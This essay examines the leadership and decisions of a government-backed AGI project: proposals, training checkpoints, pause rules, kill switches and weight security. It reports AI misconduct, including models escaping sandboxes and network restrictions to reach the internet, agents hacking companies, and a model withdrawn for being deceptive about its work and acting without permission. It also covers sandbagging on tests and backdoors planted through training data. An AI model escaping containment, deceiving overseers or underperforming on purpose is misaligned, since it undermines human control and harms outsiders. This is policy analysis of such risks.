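# Who should lead a government-backed AGI project, and what the job demands

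## What is a government-backed AGI project, and does one exist?

A government-backed AGI project is a state-funded, state-directed or state-owned effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since 2024, a former AI lab employee has predicted such a project in the United States, and a think tank and a commission that advises Congress have called for one. Here, "director" means the person who runs the project day to day and answers for its results.

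Private companies now do most of the work on AGI. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the chips or research behind it, which is why theft comes up in nearly every argument about government involvement.

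Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) autonomously hacked outside companies in July 2026. The larger fear is about systems much more capable than those agents.

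Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. But since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general. When Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he did not mean it in President Trump's sense.

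### What there would be to direct

In the lightest form of state involvement, the labs stay private and the government regulates them, perhaps also offering tax breaks or subsidies. In June 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed modelling AI rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that regulates aircraft safety. The head of such an agency can test, delay or refuse a model, but the agency has no researchers building AGI and no weights of its own, so its head has no project to direct in the ordinary sense.

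Contracts go a step further. The US government buys its fighter jets from companies that it does not own but controls rather tightly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists the means of control: the government is the main customer, it decides who gets a security clearance, it places its own staff inside contractors' plants, and under the Defense Production Act it can force a company to put government orders first. A director in this arrangement runs a programme office, while the scientists work for the contractor. The director writes the requirements, releases the money and decides whether the product is good enough.

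In a public-private partnership, the government and the labs set up a joint body, and its director runs an organisation with researchers and a computing cluster. The partner companies would keep their own shareholders and chief executives, and much of the staff would come from firms that had recently been competing with each other.

A nationalised laboratory has no partners. The state employs the researchers and owns the chips and the weights, so the director is responsible for hiring, security and the choice of what to train next. Most people picture this form when they hear "Manhattan Project", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

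The director of an international consortium would answer to several governments. Advocates of a consortium usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a satellite network and gave members votes roughly in line with their investment and use. Keeping the work secret would be difficult. Bostrom observes that an international staff is no problem in fundamental physics, but that in an AGI project a single leak could give away the model before anyone had made it safe.

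The job of leading a government-backed AGI project depends on how the project is organised. The head of a regulator enforces rules, and the head of a contract programme buys work from developers. Only the director of a partnership, a state laboratory or a consortium is in charge of the people who build the system. Much of the disagreement about who should lead a project arises because people have different versions of the job in mind.

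### Who has proposed one

The best-known account is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His account is mainly a forecast. He expects the government to ignore the technology until it becomes frightening and then act suddenly, as it did with Covid in March 2020. In his scenario, the leading labs merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.

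He does not expect literal nationalisation, though he does not rule it out. He guesses that the project would be a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, or something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how it would be organised or what chain of command would be sensible. His only comments on the person in charge are a list of tasks and the remark "They better be good, I'll say that."

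Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended the idea to Congress in its annual report. Congress created the commission to study the security side of trade with China. The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of 32.

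The commissioners borrowed the name of the bomb programme for a large procurement scheme. They asked for the executive branch to have the authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to fund them. They also asked for the AI supply chain to receive a "DX Rating", the Pentagon's top priority grade, which obliges suppliers to fill orders with that rating ahead of all others. They named no director for the project and no agency to house it.

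Their definition of AGI also shifts. It begins with systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and ends with systems that surpass the smartest people at every task. The first is AGI as most people use the term, and the second is close to superintelligence, so a director with that text as a mandate would not know when the job was finished.

The Commission's 2025 report provides little public information. One of its priority recommendations covers the race in advanced technologies, including AI, but it is in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

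The third proposal does say who should lead. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, its January 2025 memo to the president, recommends several "moonshot" programmes in parallel, on the grounds that AGI is not purely a hardware contest and the country can afford more than one attempt. One of these is a computing cluster on a military base near Washington. The president's AI czar would oversee it and a general officer would run it, an arrangement modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme of 2020. The stated reason for choosing a general is "efficient execution and coordination". That reason is sensible if building AGI is mostly construction and logistics, but weaker if the hard part is deciding whether a new model is safe to run.

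### Should there be a project at all?

Schmidt himself raised one of the main objections two months after the memo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat. Data centres on that scale are impossible to hide. A rival government that saw them being built would foresee either American dominance or an American accident. It would find both intolerable and would have good reason to sabotage the project first.

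Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, had already argued more bluntly in 2024 that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the country that builds it first would lose along with everyone else. If he is right, the choice of director hardly matters unless the director is willing to stop the project.

Bostrom objects to state ownership. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more ordinary corporations build AGI, people and governments around the world buy shares, and the host government regulates and promises not to seize the company. He thinks property law is more reliable than any institution politicians might invent in a hurry, and that a company and a government that can each block the other are safer than a security agency alone. Foreign powers with a stake in the profits would also have less reason to race or sabotage.

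Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to support his claim that this would be fairer. The coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction *p* of people hold equal shares in something and the rest hold none, it is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a purely American project has a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every citizen has an equal say in it. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Like other readers, I find that gap small, but a more serious problem is that the comparison treats owning shares as having influence, even though founders in Bostrom's own illustration could hold shares with 1,000 votes each.

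The most detailed alternative on the table is newer. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would leave the labs in private hands and slow them down. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) lists its five parts:

- Labs would assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release, and disclose serious incidents.
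- Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A newly trained model could not help build more capable successors for 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- Authorities could halt the training or use of extremely capable models that fail safety standards.

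Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then reach AGI first. He also runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would stay private under the plan. Its own trial waiting period is 14 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts they would be effective. He argues that a lab could game a compulsory risk report if it wanted to, and that evaluators already inside the labs have not received the full access the companies promised.

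Others reject the project on broader grounds. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technology attracts calls for state ownership. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

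Supporters reply that the private alternative is worse than its defenders admit. Aschenbrenner first argues in *Situational Awareness* that if China can steal a model's weights, an American lab's caution protects nobody, because China would then decide how carefully to proceed. He then asks why an unelected chief executive should command what may be the world's most powerful weapon, when courts, legislatures and military law have restrained governments for centuries. Ackerman (2026) raises the same worry from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objecting to leaving a weapon of mass destruction with oligarchs.

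Aschenbrenner answers the charge of provocation by proposing a bargain. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack with it, and other countries would give up their own projects. Rivals would have to trust a promise they could not enforce once the project had succeeded, so the bargain does not really answer the objection.

Aschenbrenner's argument from theft is better, but it shows only that the labs need the state's help with security. A government can vet a private company's staff and guard its buildings without owning it, as Bostrom's list of controls over defence contractors shows.

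Supporters' strongest argument is about speed. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to start doing AI research themselves and to compress years of progress into months, with hard choices arriving every week on ambiguous evidence. Rule-making cannot keep up with that. Bostrom, who does not want a nationalised project, agrees. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgment, and concludes that the faster things move, the more depends on the values and competence of the people in key posts. Both camps therefore need to choose those people well, whether they work in a state laboratory or in a company with government officials closely involved.

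### Where things stand in December 2026

No publicly known state programme is building AGI under a single director. Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that no national government was known to operate a frontier AGI effort, and the appointments since then have not changed that, because they are to coordinating roles. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, and its four leaders all hold other government posts, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead*. Its task is to coordinate federal work on AI. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, is not an AGI project either.

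Planning has gone a little further. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with a report due by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its members are to be senior defence officials. Their duties do not include building AGI, though Lawfare notes that they include planning for it.

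The Special Competitive Studies Project counts at least two national programmes in China that openly aim to reach AGI: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which focuses on basic research and training talent, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which draws on cognitive science and neuroscience. Both are government-backed AGI projects if state backing and a stated aim are enough, but neither gathers the country's best researchers and chips under one person. DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model that the think tank's staff singled out as a rival to American ones, came from a startup.

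The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast isn't over yet. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, and that part looks about right, because Townhall reports that the leading developers went to the White House after the July hacking incident and agreed to admit outside evaluators. However, the labs have not merged, and their researchers still work for private companies.

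## What would the director have to decide?

There is no state AGI project to observe, so most of what we know about the director's decisions comes from the frontier labs, whose heads already face them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) offers a detailed plan for a state project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, takes no view on whether it should, and uses interviews with experts to suggest ways to make the project less dangerous.

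For every model, someone has to decide whether to start training it, whether to continue training at each checkpoint, whether to use it in-house, whether to let it do AI research, whether to give it to the military or the public, and when to stop. A mistake at the start mostly wastes money and time, but later mistakes may be permanent.

### What the decisions are for

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to keep assessing how hard alignment is. Nobody knows, and Anthropic has said it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Alignment is probably hard if models keep deceiving people or reward hacking (earning rewards in training without doing the task) and each fix stops working on the next model, and probably easier if the fixes keep working as models grow. She wants the project to decide early how to measure the difficulty and to revise its estimate as results come in, because trial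 and error may not be an option with systems more capable than people.

Her next priority is to keep the option of not racing. A government would most likely create the project to beat China, and she agrees that stopping authoritarian states from dominating the world with AI should be a key aim. But the leaders should be able to stop racing if they learn that they cannot build AGI safely. The congressional commission's wording, "racing to and acquiring" AGI, would give a director little freedom to do that.

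Keeping open the option to slow down also takes work in advance. If the United States and China ever agreed to do so, each would need to check that the other had complied, and inspectors in a data centre cannot see which computations are forbidden. One idea is to build the checks into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that good prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted effort, so a director who started only after an alarming result would have to wait that long for them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to begin early.

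The leaders also need a plan for what to do if the project succeeds. She thinks they should use the advantage that AGI brings without violence, leave rivals their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. She concedes that this may be impossible, and says that if it is, diplomacy should come first. She also wants detailed plans for five crises: a pause by the United States, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, theft of the model's weights, and a coup from inside the project, which the director could be helping to plot.

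### Starting a run

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of data. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the director has to extrapolate from the behaviour of earlier models, small-scale experiments and reports on security. That is risky because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, new abilities sometimes surprise even a model's developers.

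The director also loses least by saying no before pre-training begins. On 30 November 2026, Amodei postponed pre-training of Anthropic's next model from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. No incident had forced the decision, but he wanted to improve alignment and the protection of the weights first. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he will extend the delay if progress by January does not satisfy him.

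A director who starts a training run too early can still stop it, but can't recover the money and months already spent. Spies would also already want the unfinished model.

### Continuing past a checkpoint

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints at which work halts until someone approves the next step: before pre-training, after it, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gains access to further systems, data or computing power. She does not mean the saved copies of a partly trained model that engineers call checkpoints.

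At each one, the technical team presents a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated next step. An oversight board must then approve by a supermajority. The people who want to proceed bear the burden of proof, as in the nuclear industry, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no such agreed figure, so the board would have to set one.

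Trouble can arrive between checkpoints, so she adds three triggers for a report from the technical teams to the leadership:

- A set interval has passed, such as a quarter.
- "Effective compute" has grown by a set factor. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently the software uses it.
- The model has shown an ability on a list drawn up beforehand.

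The choice of growth factor greatly affects how many reports the director receives. In 2025, OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, a director would receive six reports under OpenAI's interval, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. For the listed abilities, the threshold for reporting should be lower than the threshold for stopping, so that the leaders hear of a danger while they still have time to think.

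She would model her system for urgent warnings on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

All this depends on tests that a capable model may recognise, and a model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform or hide its goals. Outside evaluators are a partial remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to things such as saved checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A director could demand the same access for outside evaluators, but would still be relying on their interpretation of evidence they admit is incomplete.

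If the decision to continue turns out to be wrong, the team can delete the model or return to an earlier copy, but it cannot recall anything the model sent out in the meantime.

### Using the model inside the project

Using a model only inside the project can still be unsafe, even though the public has no access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that staff had been using internally. It was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. In one case, it was told to post some results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and published them on a public site.

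OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions, and then restored access for a limited number of staff. It also closed the public post quickly, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited the method.

That leak was harmless, but the same month OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and did do harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared such incidents to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. The director still needs evidence from limited use, because no set of tests found what OpenAI's staff found by working with the model. But getting that evidence exposes outsiders to some risk that they have not agreed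 to.

### Letting the model do AI research

Once a model is good enough, the obvious next step is to have it build its successor. This would speed up development, but Hastings-Woodhouse shows that it would also make the work harder to review. If automated researchers make development 30 times faster, people need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work as closely as before. A quarterly report would then cover as much progress as used to take seven and a half years. She wants the board to approve a hard limit on the acceleration, firm rules about how much authority AI systems can hold, and a list of safety research for them to do.

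The evidence also becomes less reliable at this stage, because models write and check much of it. Transformer reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, and describes how a capable model could subtly distort numbers or steer researchers towards dead ends. A director might not notice for several generations of models, each built on the work of the last.

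Anthropic's 14-day trial wait before a new model joins this research is long enough for a round of testing, but probably too short to reproduce what OpenAI learned from watching its own staff use a model. A director who admits a model too early can withdraw it from the research, but the project will still have the model's ideas, and people will want to use them.

### Giving the model to the military or the public

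There is a recent example of a developer refusing to release a model, at least to the public. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after its predecessor came out. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and that it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview at length. The evidence was as strong as such evidence gets, because staff could run the same tests on both models and compare the scores.

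A developer can withdraw a released model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Either way, nobody can undo what users have already done with the model.

Hastings-Woodhouse says little about the military. Her plan has the board judge technical safety and leaves strategic uses to the wider policy establishment and a separate division that studies rivals. She admits that the line between the two is blurred. If a model forecasts what an adversary will do, the board can test how often it invents things. That test would not show whether a forecast of war might help to bring one about, or how the adversary would react to learning that the model exists.

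The president or defence secretary would probably make the final decision on military use, and the director would advise them on what the model can be trusted to do. That may be the hardest advice to give honestly, because the government would be both the project's customer and its funder. An order based on bad advice may be impossible to reverse.

### Stopping

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

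During the partial halt, smaller experiments continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold with no end date. OpenAI reviewed the suspended work job by job, giving priority to safety research, and let each job restart when it met the new security standard. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

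On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, but the automatic stop failed. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that staff were then confused about whether the run should have stopped. Someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

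OpenAI later widened the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models and abandoned the training of the model that had got out. It resumed work on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that OpenAI expects to pause again.

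OpenAI writes "we" throughout its accounts, so it is not clear who made these decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Those rules put the leadership in charge of safeguards for a model, but they don't cover an alert that a reviewer has to act on within minutes.

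Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The request would go to a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. To keep the run stopped, the staff member would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour and get approval from increasingly senior people, reaching the board and a senior official several hours later. The board would decide whether to extend the pause or, once it had a satisfactory safety case, end it. The president could also order an immediate halt through the same duty officer.

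The obvious objection is that a spy or a disaffected employee could sabotage the project by repeatedly stopping work. She accepts some of this risk and expects to reduce it by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Alternatively, staff could only request a pause and a review team would decide quickly, but that is safe only if dangers develop slowly. What happened in September 2026 supports her first version, because under it the reviewer who saw the alert could have stopped the run without waiting for anyone to settle whether it should have stopped by itself.

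OpenAI has since made the mechanical part much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identity number, and that the software running the model checks whether the number is still authorised before producing anything. Cancelling the number cuts the job off. If the central system breaks down, all jobs lose access. The delay exists because the system takes a shortcut instead of checking every request afresh, and OpenAI hopes to reduce it to zero.

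The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitoring program orders the stop. In September the model kept running for more than 250 times that long while people worked out what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many stops were false alarms. A director would want both figures, because staff who have seen many false alarms become slow to believe the next alarm.

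The other change was more safety paperwork. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, or from staff use to release. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps.

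These safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and OpenAI calls that level of rigor an aspiration. The September run already had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. In fact the model could reach the internet, and although monitoring did raise an alert, the run continued. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can write a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that a project that took the requirement seriously would probably have to pause.

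### When is a pause worth it?

A pause reduces one danger and may increase another. Suppose the director's advisers produce the following estimates. The numbers are invented.

| | Carry on | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of loss of control | 10% | 6% |
| Chance that a rival finishes first | 5% | 8% |

Pausing lowers the chance of losing control by 4 percentage points and raises the chance that the rival wins by 3. If *L* is how bad loss of control would be and *R* is how bad the rival's win would be, pausing reduces the expected harm when 0.04 × *L* is larger than 0.03 × *R*, which means *R* is less than 4/3 of *L*. So the director should pause unless the rival's win would be more than a third worse than loss of control.

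The answer depends heavily on the estimates. If the pause cut the first danger only to 8%, pausing would be worthwhile only if *R* were less than two-thirds of *L*, and a director who thought the two outcomes equally bad would have to go from supporting the pause to opposing it. Experts disagree very widely about such probabilities, so errors of that size are likely.

Better estimates would not settle the decision, because no experiment measures *R* against *L*. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone, and a Chinese victory to mean a bad century, will pause, but someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction may not. The decision also depends on how the rival would fare. If it had an even chance of losing control of its own AGI, half of *R* would be *L*, and its success with an AGI it controlled would have to be two-thirds worse than loss of control for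 carrying on to make sense. If Max Tegmark is right that nobody can control AGI, *R* equals *L* and the director should pause.

Short pauses are easier to justify than the table suggests. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Eleven days is at most about 6% of that lead, while six weeks could be nearly a quarter of it. A six-month halt could use up the whole lead, and the project could not recover the lost time if the alarm proved false.

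In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a separate team estimates the risks so that people who want a particular decision cannot bias the estimates. The board then rules on technical safety, and the division that studies rivals reports on how close those rivals are. Nobody in the plan has the specific job of weighing *R* against *L*. The board should stay out of strategy as far as possible, and the people who understand the strategy do not vote on the model.

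That leaves the director or the president. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. A director serving a president with that view could expect no encouragement to pause. If an alert came at night and the evidence was too technical to explain by telephone, the director might well have to decide alone.

### Computing power, electricity, money and staff

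The director would spend most days securing chips, power, funding and staff rather than making such decisions. This work would usually happen long before anyone knew whether the next model was safe to train.

OpenAI has committed $1.4 trillion to data centres over eight years, according to Built In, an average of $175 billion a year, or about $480 million a day. A director spending public money at that rate would find it hard to tell Congress that the machines were idle. The director would do well to warn the people who approve the budget, before the first training run, that the plan includes pauses.

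A government can obtain chips in ways that a company can't. The president can use the Defense Production Act to put government orders first and to control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if a project took enough of the country's chips this way, it could effectively ban frontier training anywhere else without nationalising any company. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether the government could do this without the support of Congress or the courts. So a director's request for more chips might determine whether the private labs survive.

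The director would have to arrange electricity even earlier, because new power stations and grid connections take years to build. They would have to choose sites and sign contracts before anyone had designed the models that would run there.

Safety work also uses a share of the computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The director would have to budget for this and defend the allocation when a research team asks for the same chips.

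Staff may be the tightest limit. Few people understand both advanced AI and how to audit risk, and the project's safety teams, internal auditors and oversight board would all want to hire them. Anthropic found some of its extra safety staff by moving them from other work. According to Mathur, it had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

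## What security would the director be responsible for?

The director would be responsible for protecting the project's chips, researchers and models from theft and sabotage, including attempts by foreign intelligence services. This protection would slow the research and affect whom the project could hire and what it could tell the public.

### What needs protecting

The director's first priority would be protecting the model weights, because they are the finished product. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American policy research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief would pay only the running cost and escape the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

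Research ideas are harder to guard than models. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, found that lab researchers generally believe a single idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A frontier model fills terabytes of storage, so someone may notice if it is copied out, but nobody can check what an employee remembers. RAND has since drawn up a separate five-level scale for protecting ideas, which are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

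An attacker might also want to change the model, and anyone who can alter its training data may be able to plant hidden behaviour in the model. A former Mossad operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American AI weapon with a Chinese or Russian back door.

The director would also be responsible for protecting the project's buildings. In November 2024 Harris and Harris visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers, one of whom thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The facility had cost about $2 billion, and a few hundred thousand dollars would have fixed the weakness. Damage like that also makes theft easier, because a project that lost its secure site during a race would have to stop or move to a less secure one.

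Staff need protection as well as scrutiny, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten them. RAND's highest security level includes personal protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material.

### RAND's five levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels, which are now the standard scale. Each level is defined by which attackers it could probably stop.

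| Level | Attackers | Some of what it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products and careful logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keeping weights only on servers, with outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
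| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | Building critical protections into hardware, and four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and eight layers |

An AGI project would have to plan for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at that level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected anyone who tried to need help from the national security agencies.

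The scale measures only protection against the theft of weights, so a project could score well and still have its ideas stolen or lose its power supply. The experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

They argued in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The choice affects safety too, because researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights. A director who restricted access too tightly might shut out the people looking for signs of deception by the model.

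### Where the labs stand in 2026

None of the leading labs can be at SL5 yet. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the labs. Their draft standard of March 2026 is meant to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of putting it into effect within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on buildings and hardware, which take years to prepare, and say that commercial AI chips still fall short.

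It is less clear whether any lab has reached SL4. An expert who worked with the labs told Harris and Harris that reaching it would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". By that estimate, a lab that started when their report came out in April 2025 could have finished in October 2026 at the earliest.

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had concluded that its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic does not say which RAND security level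 this work meets, but RAND lists cutting access to the weights as a critical part of SL3, so at least some of the work belongs to the middle of the scale.

Thiergart and colleagues regard a lab close to automating AI research as the main case for SL5, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. On their schedule, SL5 would be ready at about the same time as the models it is meant to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) allows more than five years for SL5, so work begun when it was published would finish in 2031 or later.

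### What insiders told Gladstone

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They spent 12 months studying how the United States could run a superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and data centre executives.

In an earlier investigation, lab employees said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some top labs had shut down requests for better security. One researcher repeated a workplace joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", since China was probably spying on all of it. A former OpenAI researcher later described two weaknesses that together would have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable secrets. He said managers had known about them for months without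 acting.

Harris and Harris acknowledge that most labs have improved their security somewhat, but conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all of them and that the United States has no real lead until it secures them.

Readers can't check a conclusion that strong, because the sources are anonymous and the authors have redacted parts of the text. They cite public cases of espionage, such as a Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. The authors also favour strong state action, and people who agreed with them may have been more willing to talk. Their interviews are good evidence that the labs were easy to steal from, but weaker evidence that China had stolen from all of them.

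The supply-chain findings are easier to check because they concern who makes what. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of the small chips that monitor servers and keep running even when the servers are off. The vast majority of transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could be used for sabotage. Almost all the capacity to package AI chips (join them to memory and other components) was in Taiwan. A former intelligence official said the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to its final installation.

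No director could move production to America on a schedule like Aschenbrenner's, and Harris and Harris expect the move to take years. They also think that if superintelligence arrived within about two years, the country would probably already have enough chips to train it. A director who expected a short project might therefore do better to replace the few most dangerous parts than to wait for new factories.

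### Vetting the staff

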